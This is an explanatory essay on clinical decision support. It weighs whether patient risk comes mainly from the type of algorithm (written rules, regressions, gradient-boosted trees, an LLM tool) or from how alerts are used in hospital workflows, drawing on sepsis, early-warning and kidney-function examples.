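# Whether the Risk of Clinical Decision Support Lies in the Type of Algorithm or in How Its Output Is Used

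## What clinical decision support is and how rules differ from learned models

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, risk estimates or advice while they make decisions. Researchers built the first systems in the 1970s, mostly as academic projects with poor links to hospital records. CDS is now usually part of the electronic health record and runs while a doctor prescribes or a nurse charts vital signs (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, 2020). Warnings about harmful drug combinations are among the most common forms. Other systems suggest doses, remind staff about vaccinations, flag possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or calculate an early warning score, a number indicating how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate soon.

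Clinical decision support software takes two broad forms. A rule-based alert is a warning that fires when a patient's data meet conditions that experts set in advance. A learned model uses logic that a computer has estimated from the records of past patients. People disagree about how much this difference matters for safety. Some think the danger lies in the algorithm, and that learned models bring hazards that written rules do not. Others think it lies mostly in the workflow, which includes who receives the output, when, in what form, and what they can and should do next.

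### From a patient's data to the patient's outcome

A 70-year-old woman is on a general ward with a chest infection. A nurse measures her vital signs and types them into the record. Software turns the readings into a score and, if the score is above a set threshold, sends an alert to a screen or pager. Whoever reads the alert decides whether they agree with it and whether to call a doctor. The doctor, if called, decides whether to change the treatment, and the woman recovers or gets worse. Harm can arise at any of these steps, and the algorithm carries out only one of them.

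Risk can enter before the algorithm runs. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, since such patients are prone to dangerous infections. The reminder depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, but 71% of patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry. Even a flawless rule could therefore miss most of the patients it was meant to protect.

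A rule's logic can be wrong. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System for Monitoring and Management of Oral Anticoagulation With Warfarin* describes testing a rule-based system with about 210 written messages for managing warfarin, a blood thinner. Most of the errors the developers found were misplaced parentheses and connectors in the commands, along with spelling mistakes. Correct rules also go out of date as medical practice changes. Learned models have a similar problem called dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or records that makes a model less accurate than it was on its training data.

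Someone then has to choose the threshold. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) records that the designers of Britain's NEWS worried about errors in both directions. A trigger that was too sensitive could overwhelm the response teams, and one that was not sensitive enough would fail to call them when they were needed.

A system can show a clinician the same score as an interruptive alert (a pop-up that blocks the screen until someone responds) or as a coloured number in the chart that nobody has to open. Clinicians may override an alert (dismiss it without following its advice), and many irrelevant alerts make appropriate responses less common (alert fatigue). Clinicians may also follow output that is wrong, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (overreliance). Even a clinician who reads an alert correctly still needs someone to call.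 The Royal College of Physicians reports that, before NEWS, many British hospitals that used early warning scores did not have the right mix of trained staff to respond to a high score, especially at night.

### How different algorithms reach their output

A drug-interaction rule is a set of branches, and a pharmacist can read each one and check the evidence behind it. *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG*, a draft guide from the health-data standards organisation HL7, gives a full example for warfarin taken with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) such as ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. If the NSAID is diclofenac applied to the skin or eye, the rule calls for no special precautions, because little of the drug reaches the blood. If it is any other NSAID and the patient also takes a medicine that protects the stomach, the rule advises assessing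 the risk and acting if necessary. If the patient takes no such medicine and is over 65, has had a stomach bleed or ulcer, or takes certain other drugs such as steroids, the advice is stricter: "use only if benefit outweighs risk".

Most installed rules are much cruder. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, note that most systems issue alerts based on the pair of drugs alone, whatever the dose or the patient's laboratory results. They wrote eight rules that used this context and ran them on three months of records from an Arizona hospital. The new rules could have cut interruptive alerts by more than half. The test used past records, with no clinicians responding, but it suggests that rule-based systems can differ considerably in quality.

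A point score such as NEWS2, the 2017 version of NEWS, adds up points for a patient's vital signs. Each sign gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. Suppose the woman on the ward takes 21 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). She is fully alert (0). She scores 6 under the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A patient who scores 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and one who scores 7 or more needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths instead of 21, the woman would have scored 4, and a ward nurse would have decided whether to do anything more.

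Logistic regression replaces the bands with a smooth curve. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the patient's measurements. The b's are weights, which a computer sets so that the predicted risks match what happened to past patients as closely as possible. A toy model with invented weights might start at −4.5, then add 0.15 for every breath per minute above 16 and 0.03 for every heartbeat per minute above 80. For the same woman, the sum is −4.5 + 0.75 + 0.72 = −3.03, which gives a risk of 4.6%. At 20 breaths a minute, her risk would be 4.0%. That one-breath difference changes her risk by about half a percentage point, whereas on NEWS2 it changed her score by two points and moved her across a threshold. But if a hospital decides to alert at, say, 4.5%, one breath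 again determines whether she triggers an alert.

Real models of this kind have more inputs. In *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (2025), van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues examined 12 systems for predicting patient deterioration that hospitals had used. One of them, the Advance Alert Monitor of the American health-care group Kaiser Permanente, is a logistic regression on 30 variables, some of which also enter as squares, cubes or logarithms.

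More complex learned models drop the single weighted sum. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* evaluates a version of the deterioration score eCART that is a gradient-boosted model. The training program builds a small decision tree, which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no splits, then adds many more trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The final score combines all the trees. A fast pulse can therefore raise the score more in a patient with low blood pressure than in one with normal pressure. The review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* says the advantage of machine learning over point scores is that it can use trends and relationships among vital signs. Simpler models can use trends too, as when Kaiser Permanente's developers included one as a variable in a logistic regression.

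A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works differently again. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, first used decision trees embedded in its record system. These covered some common conditions but could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians see, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda then moved to an LLM tool called AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read the clinician's notes, including free text, and returned written guidance with a green, yellow or red signal.

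The model acquired its general abilities from large amounts of text, not from rules written for each disease or weights fitted to a table of Penda's patients. The developers steered it with written instructions that set out its role, Kenyan conditions and explicit severity thresholds for each colour. It can also fail in ways that a point score cannot. A second paper by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reports that physicians found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 (3.4%) of the 1,469 responses they reviewed from an earlier version. In one case the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision".

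### What "type of algorithm" can mean

The contrast between rules and learned models combines four distinctions that need not coincide. People may write the logic, or a computer may learn it. A clinician may or may not be able to read the logic and see why a given patient set off an alert. Developers may freeze the algorithm or keep revising it. The output may be a yes or no, or a probability.

Learned logic can be easy to read, as in a regression with a handful of weights, and written logic can be hard to follow once it runs to hundreds of conditions, as the stray parentheses in the warfarin system suggest. A learned model also does not necessarily keep learning after it is trained. Its weights can stay fixed for years, while an editor may change a drug rule every month. An LLM tool can change when the supplier releases a new model or when the clinic rewrites the instructions.

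A hospital can turn any probability into a yes or no by setting a threshold, but the probability's usefulness depends on how trustworthy it is. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested ChatGPT's estimates of the risk of a complication after bleeding around the brain. In the main analysis, ChatGPT separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients no worse than two intensive care specialists did, but its stated confidence was not a reliable sign that it was right.

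The line between written rules and learned models is blurry. NEWS counts as a rule-based score because people chose its points. But its designers built on an older score, whose developers had adjusted the cut-offs by trial and error on patient data until it predicted deaths within 24 hours as well as they could manage. They were doing by hand roughly what a training program does. In *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS)*, Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues used the same 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions, but let a decision-tree program find the cut-offs. They assigned points according to how far the death rate in each band exceeded the average. The learned score was almost identical to NEWS in structure and accuracy.

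The researchers also had to correct it manually. No patient in the data with a temperature below 32.1°C had died within 24 hours, presumably because there were very few such patients, so the procedure would have given dangerous hypothermia zero points. The researchers assigned three instead.

The label "AI" is looser still. Van der Vegt and colleagues examined 12 deployed systems and classed them all as artificial intelligence, but six used logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the current wave of AI. Five used variants of decision trees and one used a deep neural network. The choice of algorithm did not always depend on accuracy, since three teams cited operational limits, such as a records system that came with logistic regression built in. The neural network, DEWS, used only four vital signs, the fewest inputs of any system, whereas CHARTwatch, which combined logistic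 regression with another method, used 111 variables. The review found 13 design decisions that could affect accuracy, including which algorithm to use, which patients to leave out of the training data, and what should count as deterioration. Developers gave a reason for 44% of the decisions they reported.

That last choice brings hospital practice into the model. Most of the systems were trained to predict death or an unplanned move to intensive care, but hospitals differ in whom they move there. A patient who deteriorates but recovers on the ward goes into the training data as someone who never deteriorated.

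### How to measure accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of non-cases that do not. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours, Badriyah and colleagues measured 0.877 for their learned score and 0.873 for NEWS. The AUROC does not show how many alerts a ward will get. With either score, staff would have had to respond to a quarter of all readings to catch about 83% of the patients who would die within a day, but the trigger had to be 5 points on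 the learned score and 4 on NEWS. A hospital that swapped one score for the other without changing the threshold would have unintentionally changed its alert rate.

For the person who receives the alerts, the number that matters most is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who have or will develop the problem:

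PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. This prevalence is realistic, since patients deteriorate in about 2% of US hospital admissions, according to van der Vegt and colleagues.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
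|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 147 | 163 |
| No alert | 4 | 833 | 837 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 16 out of 163, or about 10%. About nine in ten alerts are false, even though the system classifies about 85% of all patients correctly. This happens because the event is rare, so the 15% of patients without it who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of patients with it who are correctly flagged.

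If the same software is used at the same threshold in a unit where 10% of patients will deteriorate, the PPV rises to 37%, provided sensitivity and specificity hold up. PPV therefore depends on where an algorithm is used as well as on the algorithm itself, and a hospital can improve it by choosing where to switch the system on.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one sepsis model with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, and another with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. In a ward of 1,000 patients with 20 true cases, the first would find about 5 of them and raise about 20 false alarms. The second would find 18 and raise about 353. Both are learned models, but the second would give nurses far more alarms to check.

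### What would count as an answer

Risk means the probability and severity of harm to patients. Severe harm can be unlikely, and a count of errors alone doesn't show how severe or probable the harm is. In the review of Penda's earlier tool, physicians found safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 notes clinicians had written before consulting the software. They judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 137 cases, but thought harm certain in only 42.

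Those figures also show that care without the software carries risk, so the relevant measure is how much the software changes that risk. The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of the encounters, and in 67 of those, some or all of the advice reached the final notes. It also reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes in 118 encounters. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

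Serious harm is rare, so measuring it directly requires very large studies. The later randomised trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 patients and recorded 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in the rarest outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Most studies of decision support therefore use measures that are easier to collect, such as accuracy, the number of alerts or the time to treatment, which are informative about risk only to the extent that they track harm.

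A hospital could test whether the type of algorithm matters by replacing a written score with a learned model while keeping its screens, staff and response rules the same. If patients then came to much more or much less harm, the type would matter. It could also keep the algorithm and change who receives the alerts or whether the alerts interrupt their work. If this changed harm more than replacing the algorithm did, use would matter more. The effect of a new algorithm may also depend on the workflow around it, in which case it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk comes from the algorithm and what share from the workflow.

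Both comparisons are hard to run fairly. A NEWS score of 5 is not equivalent to a predicted risk of 5%, so researchers who swap algorithms have to match them on something, such as the number of alerts or the share of cases caught. Comparing one rule with one learned model also reveals little about the two classes, because quality varies so much within each. When the designers of NEWS tried to judge the scores already in use, they could not tell a poor score from a good one that staff had responded to badly unless the speed and nature of the clinical response were the same. Hospitals seldom change one thing at a time. A new model often arrives with new screens, new training and a new team to answer the alerts, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

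## The case that the type of algorithm determines the risk

People who think the type of algorithm determines the risk argue that mistakes are easier to find in a written rule than in a learned model. If the warfarin rule gives the wrong advice about a patient, a pharmacist can follow the branches that the patient's data took and find the bad one. When a neural network gives the wrong advice, no single weight will look like a mistake, even if its developers print out every one. A hospital can also read a written rule before switching it on and test it line by line. A learned model can absorb misleading patterns from old records, lose accuracy without anyone noticing, and fail in ways that nobody has documented.

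### The argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds of black box. One is a function too complicated for any human to understand, and the other is a function whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin does not propose a return to handwritten rules. A computer can still learn from data, but developers should restrict it to forms that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a point score with a handful of items. One way to do this is to search for the model f that minimises

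(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

where size could be the number of rules in the list. λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin's main example comes from criminal justice. A program of this kind produced three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. Experts designed COMPAS, so it is not a learned model, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin therefore classifies algorithms by whether people can read them, and both the readable and unreadable groups include written rules and learned models.

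Rudin argues that readable models often lose little accuracy compared with black boxes when the data are a table of meaningful measurements, such as vital signs and blood tests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Some developers keep the black box and train a second, simpler model to explain it. The simpler model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one prediction in ten, and the user does not know which one. It takes experiments to determine whether explanations still help clinicians catch errors.

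Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, gives a current legal version of the argument. Programmers build ordinary software function by function, so a reviewer can check whether each part turns the right inputs into the right outputs. A neural network's design reveals almost nothing about what it does, because its function comes from training. Engineers have used the same design to recognise speech, images and neutrino collisions. A reviewer inspecting a trained network may not even be able to tell whether it uses a critical input. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had used the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient.

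Kim believes that testing is the only way to evaluate such a model, and that results from the developer's own data are a poor guide. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on outside data. An update can also make earlier test results no longer apply, since two networks with the same design and training data may still behave differently.

Kim distinguishes linear from nonlinear models and would treat linear ones much like ordinary software. In a linear model, each input has its own weight, and a reviewer can work out its effect separately from the others. In a nonlinear model, the weights interact and their effects cannot be separated. This boundary differs slightly from Rudin's. A three-rule list learned from data is nonlinear but anyone can read it, while a linear model is no use to a reviewer if the vendor keeps the weights secret. Kim's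 boundary also differs from the everyday contrast between rules and AI, since the logistic regressions that van der Vegt and colleagues classed as AI would presumably count as linear.

### The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The best-known example of a misleading pattern comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team decided not to use them on patients.

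The project had also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the records. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and a hospital that followed this rule might have sent people with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

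The researchers reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned this pattern too, since the rule program had found it. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could correct this by changing the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

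About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and trained a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

Logistic regression gives each variable one weight, whereas this model gives each variable a curve, f, fitted to the data. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw any that seem dangerous. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On these data, at least, Rudin was right that a model can be readable without being less accurate.

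The asthma effect was still there. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the same work, adds that the 1990s rule program had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but that the neural network had probably learned them. The team had therefore been right to suspect that the network contained other problems they could not see.

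This is good evidence that people find such errors more easily in a readable model. It is weaker evidence that some learned models are more prone to these errors than others, since the rule program, the logistic regression and the later model all picked up the pattern in the records that made asthma look protective. An expert writing rules by hand would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

One example complicates the view that the risk lies in the algorithm alone. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, and under that care asthma does predict survival. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

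### The Epic Sepsis Model

The pneumonia team caught its problem before a clinical trial, but the Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of US hospitals before independent researchers showed how poorly it could perform. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018. This version was a logistic regression that rescored each patient every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

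*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

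Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor probably also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards may look accurate without telling the doctor anything new.

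Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. But the model would then have missed even more cases, and its AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 sets of results for version 1 and found an overall score of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The review also found that Epic's deterioration score did about as well elsewhere (0.79) as in the company's own tests (0.80), so learned models do not always perform worse in new settings.

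The sepsis model fits Kim's version of the argument badly, although it is often used as a warning about machine learning. It was a logistic regression, which should be on the easy side of Kim's line. It was a black box because Epic owned it and outsiders could not inspect it freely, which is Rudin's second kind of black box. Its low accuracy did not make it useless, since patients in a randomised trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland got antibiotics sooner when staff received its warnings.

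In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model, which combines many decision trees and can be tuned on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across these systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

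By Kim's criterion, a riskier type of model replaced a safer one, and accuracy improved at all four health systems. The switch to trees may not explain the improvement, because Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the predictors and the definition of sepsis, and the hospitals did their own tuning. Still, the health systems kept their workflows the same and changed only which model triggered the alerts, which comes close to isolating the effect of the algorithm. But the researchers did not set out to measure deaths or other outcomes, so it is unclear whether the improvement in accuracy made patients safer.

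With version 2, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so using one hospital's threshold at another could produce far too many alerts or far too few. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and this applied to 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

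### Dataset shift and the arrival of COVID-19

A model can pass a local test and then lose accuracy as the hospital changes. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the data supported the nurses' reports.

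Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. The model's coefficients were fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, but the patients had changed. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone and those who remained were sicker on average.

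Dataset shift can take two forms. In the first, the mix of patients changes while each measurement keeps its meaning. A model may then flag more people because more people are ill, and its PPV could even go up. In the second, the meaning of the measurements changes. Fever and fast breathing that once pointed to a bacterial infection might now point to a virus, which antibiotics do not treat. Wong and colleagues counted alerts and did not measure accuracy, so they could not determine whether the model had become worse. They point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

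A written rule would probably have produced more alerts too. Many hospitals screened for sepsis with the SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, which count abnormal values of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cells. COVID-19 can make all four abnormal. A doctor could have predicted the extra alerts by reading the SIRS criteria, but nobody outside Epic could easily have predicted them for the sepsis model.

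### The view that rules are the riskier type

Some people agree that the type of algorithm matters but think written rules are the dangerous type, because they don't account for context. A SIRS rule usually fires when at least two of the four signs are abnormal. The woman with a chest infection in the earlier example has three abnormal signs, and so might a much younger person with ordinary flu. The rule treats them alike, regardless of their age, other illnesses or condition an hour earlier. On this view, a hospital that insists on readable rules accepts more errors so that it can understand why they happen.

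Research on sepsis prediction gives this case some support. Wong and colleagues (2026) conclude that version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is more accurate than SIRS and two other clinical scores, but they base this on other published results and did not run the scores on their own patients. Part of the case against written rules applies only to crude ones. Rules can take context into account, as those of Chou and colleagues did, but someone has to maintain every condition that is added.

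### How written rules break without anyone noticing

The argument for rules depends on somebody reading them. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where staff had written the rules themselves and had full access to the code.

The first malfunction involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. An alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code and no alerts. Because the rule applied only after a year of treatment, the error had no effect for the first twelve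 months. The number of alerts then fell gradually as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear in a demonstration. The team fixed it the next day. They estimated that about 9,800 alerts had failed to appear, though one patient could account for several.

The researchers then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found a worse case, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead that had not fired for 850 days. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, apparently while meaning to edit a different one. Neither condition had a value to match, so both were always false and the rule never fired. The staff's change log had no record of the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

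The two other failures produced too many alerts. In the first, the system fired about 1.24 million alerts after a software upgrade, when the researchers would have expected 381,000. One recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the second, a separate drug database restarted and stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a medicine that prevents clots. Doctors then received alerts recommending aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were already taking one.

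Users complained about the extra alerts almost at once, but the missing ones went unnoticed for years. Other hospitals have similar problems. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching them all before they reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same causes recurring across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the rest of the body. The warfarin rule makes the same distinction between routes for diclofenac applied to the skin.

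None of these studies measured harm to patients. Written software can cause such harm, and Kim's own article cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

The Boston failures undermine only part of the case for rules. Once someone suspected the amiodarone rule, the team could find the faulty line and correct it within a day, which is much harder with a neural network. But being able to read the rule did not help them notice the problem in the first place. A learned model that takes amiodarone as an input and looks for code 40 would also go wrong when the code changed, and the error might be harder to notice, because its scores might drift by only a few points and no alert would be missing.

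### Bias in a simple formula

A formula can be fully readable and still treat a group of patients unfairly. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The CKD-EPI equation, which came into wide use after 2009, also used age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data used to develop the equation, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function, and the multiplier applied that average difference to every Black patient.

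In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. The adjustment for race would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so the patient had to wait until their kidneys deteriorated further before they could start. In 2021 researchers published a new version of the equation without race, and the main American kidney organisations recommended it.

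Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a readable model, and the kidney equation partly supports this. Critics could name the exact number they objected to, but that number had been public for more than a decade, and an older equation had contained a similar term since 1999. If a model is secret, outsiders have to look for bias in its results. Wong and colleagues compared the accuracy of Epic's version 2 across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed the groups' underlying rates of sepsis.

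### Failure modes by type of algorithm

| Type | Failure | Cause | How staff can detect it | How staff can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Alert stops firing | A code changes in another system, or someone edits the wrong rule | Plot firing rates over time; run test patients through the live system | Correct the rule; retest all rules after any change |
| Written rule | Alert fires for patients who do not need it | The rule ignores context such as dose, route or laboratory results | Review a sample of alerts against patients' records | Add the missing conditions, and maintain them |
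| Learned model | Score is too low for patients who are in danger | Past treatment hid their risk in the training data | Read the weights or curves; in an opaque model, test groups that doctors consider high-risk | Edit the weight or curve; otherwise remove the variable or retrain |
| Learned model | Accuracy is lower than the developer reported | Different patients, a different definition of the outcome, or predictors that reflect what doctors already suspect | Test on local records, counting only scores from before doctors acted | Redefine the outcome, drop the predictor, or retrain on local data |
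| Learned model | Accuracy falls after installation | Dataset shift | Track accuracy as well as the number of alerts | Pause the alerts, adjust the threshold or retrain |
| Either | Sudden flood of wrong output | A software upgrade or a fault in a connected database | User complaints; automatic monitoring of connected systems | Fix the fault; test in the live system after upgrades |
| Either | Errors fall mainly on one group | A biased term, or biased data behind the formula | Read the formula; compare errors between groups | Refit without the term, then compare the groups again |

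## The case that the way output is used determines the risk

Decision support gives advice, which affects a patient only through what someone then does or fails to do. When the amiodarone alert in Boston stopped firing, patients came to harm only if the drug affected the thyroid and no doctor thought to order a thyroid test without the reminder. People who attribute the risk to workflow conclude that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, staff and tasks, and that an algorithm on its own is neither safe nor dangerous.

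Suppose the same dosing program gives wrong advice for 100 patients a year at each of two hospitals. At one, pharmacists check every dose and stop 95 of the errors, so five wrong doses reach patients. At the other, nobody checks routinely and the doctors happen to catch 40, so 60 wrong doses reach patients. But a program that made half as many errors would also halve the wrong doses at both hospitals, as long as the staff stayed equally alert. Use matters because advice passes through people, but the claim that it matters more than the algorithm needs evidence.

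### Software as one part of a system

Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, list eight things that affect whether health software works safely:

- the hardware and software
- the clinical content, meaning the text, numbers and images that the software handles
- the interface
- the people, from developers to patients
- workflow and communication
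- the organisation's own policies and culture
- outside rules and regulations
- measurement and monitoring of the results

The algorithm belongs to the first two. Sittig and Singh do not rank or sequence the eight, because each depends on the others. The amiodarone failure involved at least four: content (the drug code), software (the outdated rule), communication and monitoring. Better communication or monitoring could have prevented or shortened the failure even if the rule's medical logic had not improved.

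The model works best as a checklist for investigators. It assigns no weights, so almost any accident will fit it, including one caused almost entirely by a bad algorithm. The definition of an error can also settle part of the dispute in advance. In *Defining health information technology-related errors*, Sittig and Singh count unavailable software, malfunctions and incorrect use as errors of the technology. An investigator who adopts that definition will find problems of use that a search for malfunctions would miss.

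*Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that an AI system can beat humans in bench tests and still be unsafe or ineffective once a hospital installs it. Few researchers check for this. In a review of 17 studies of AI conversational agents in health care, only one study had reported on patient safety.

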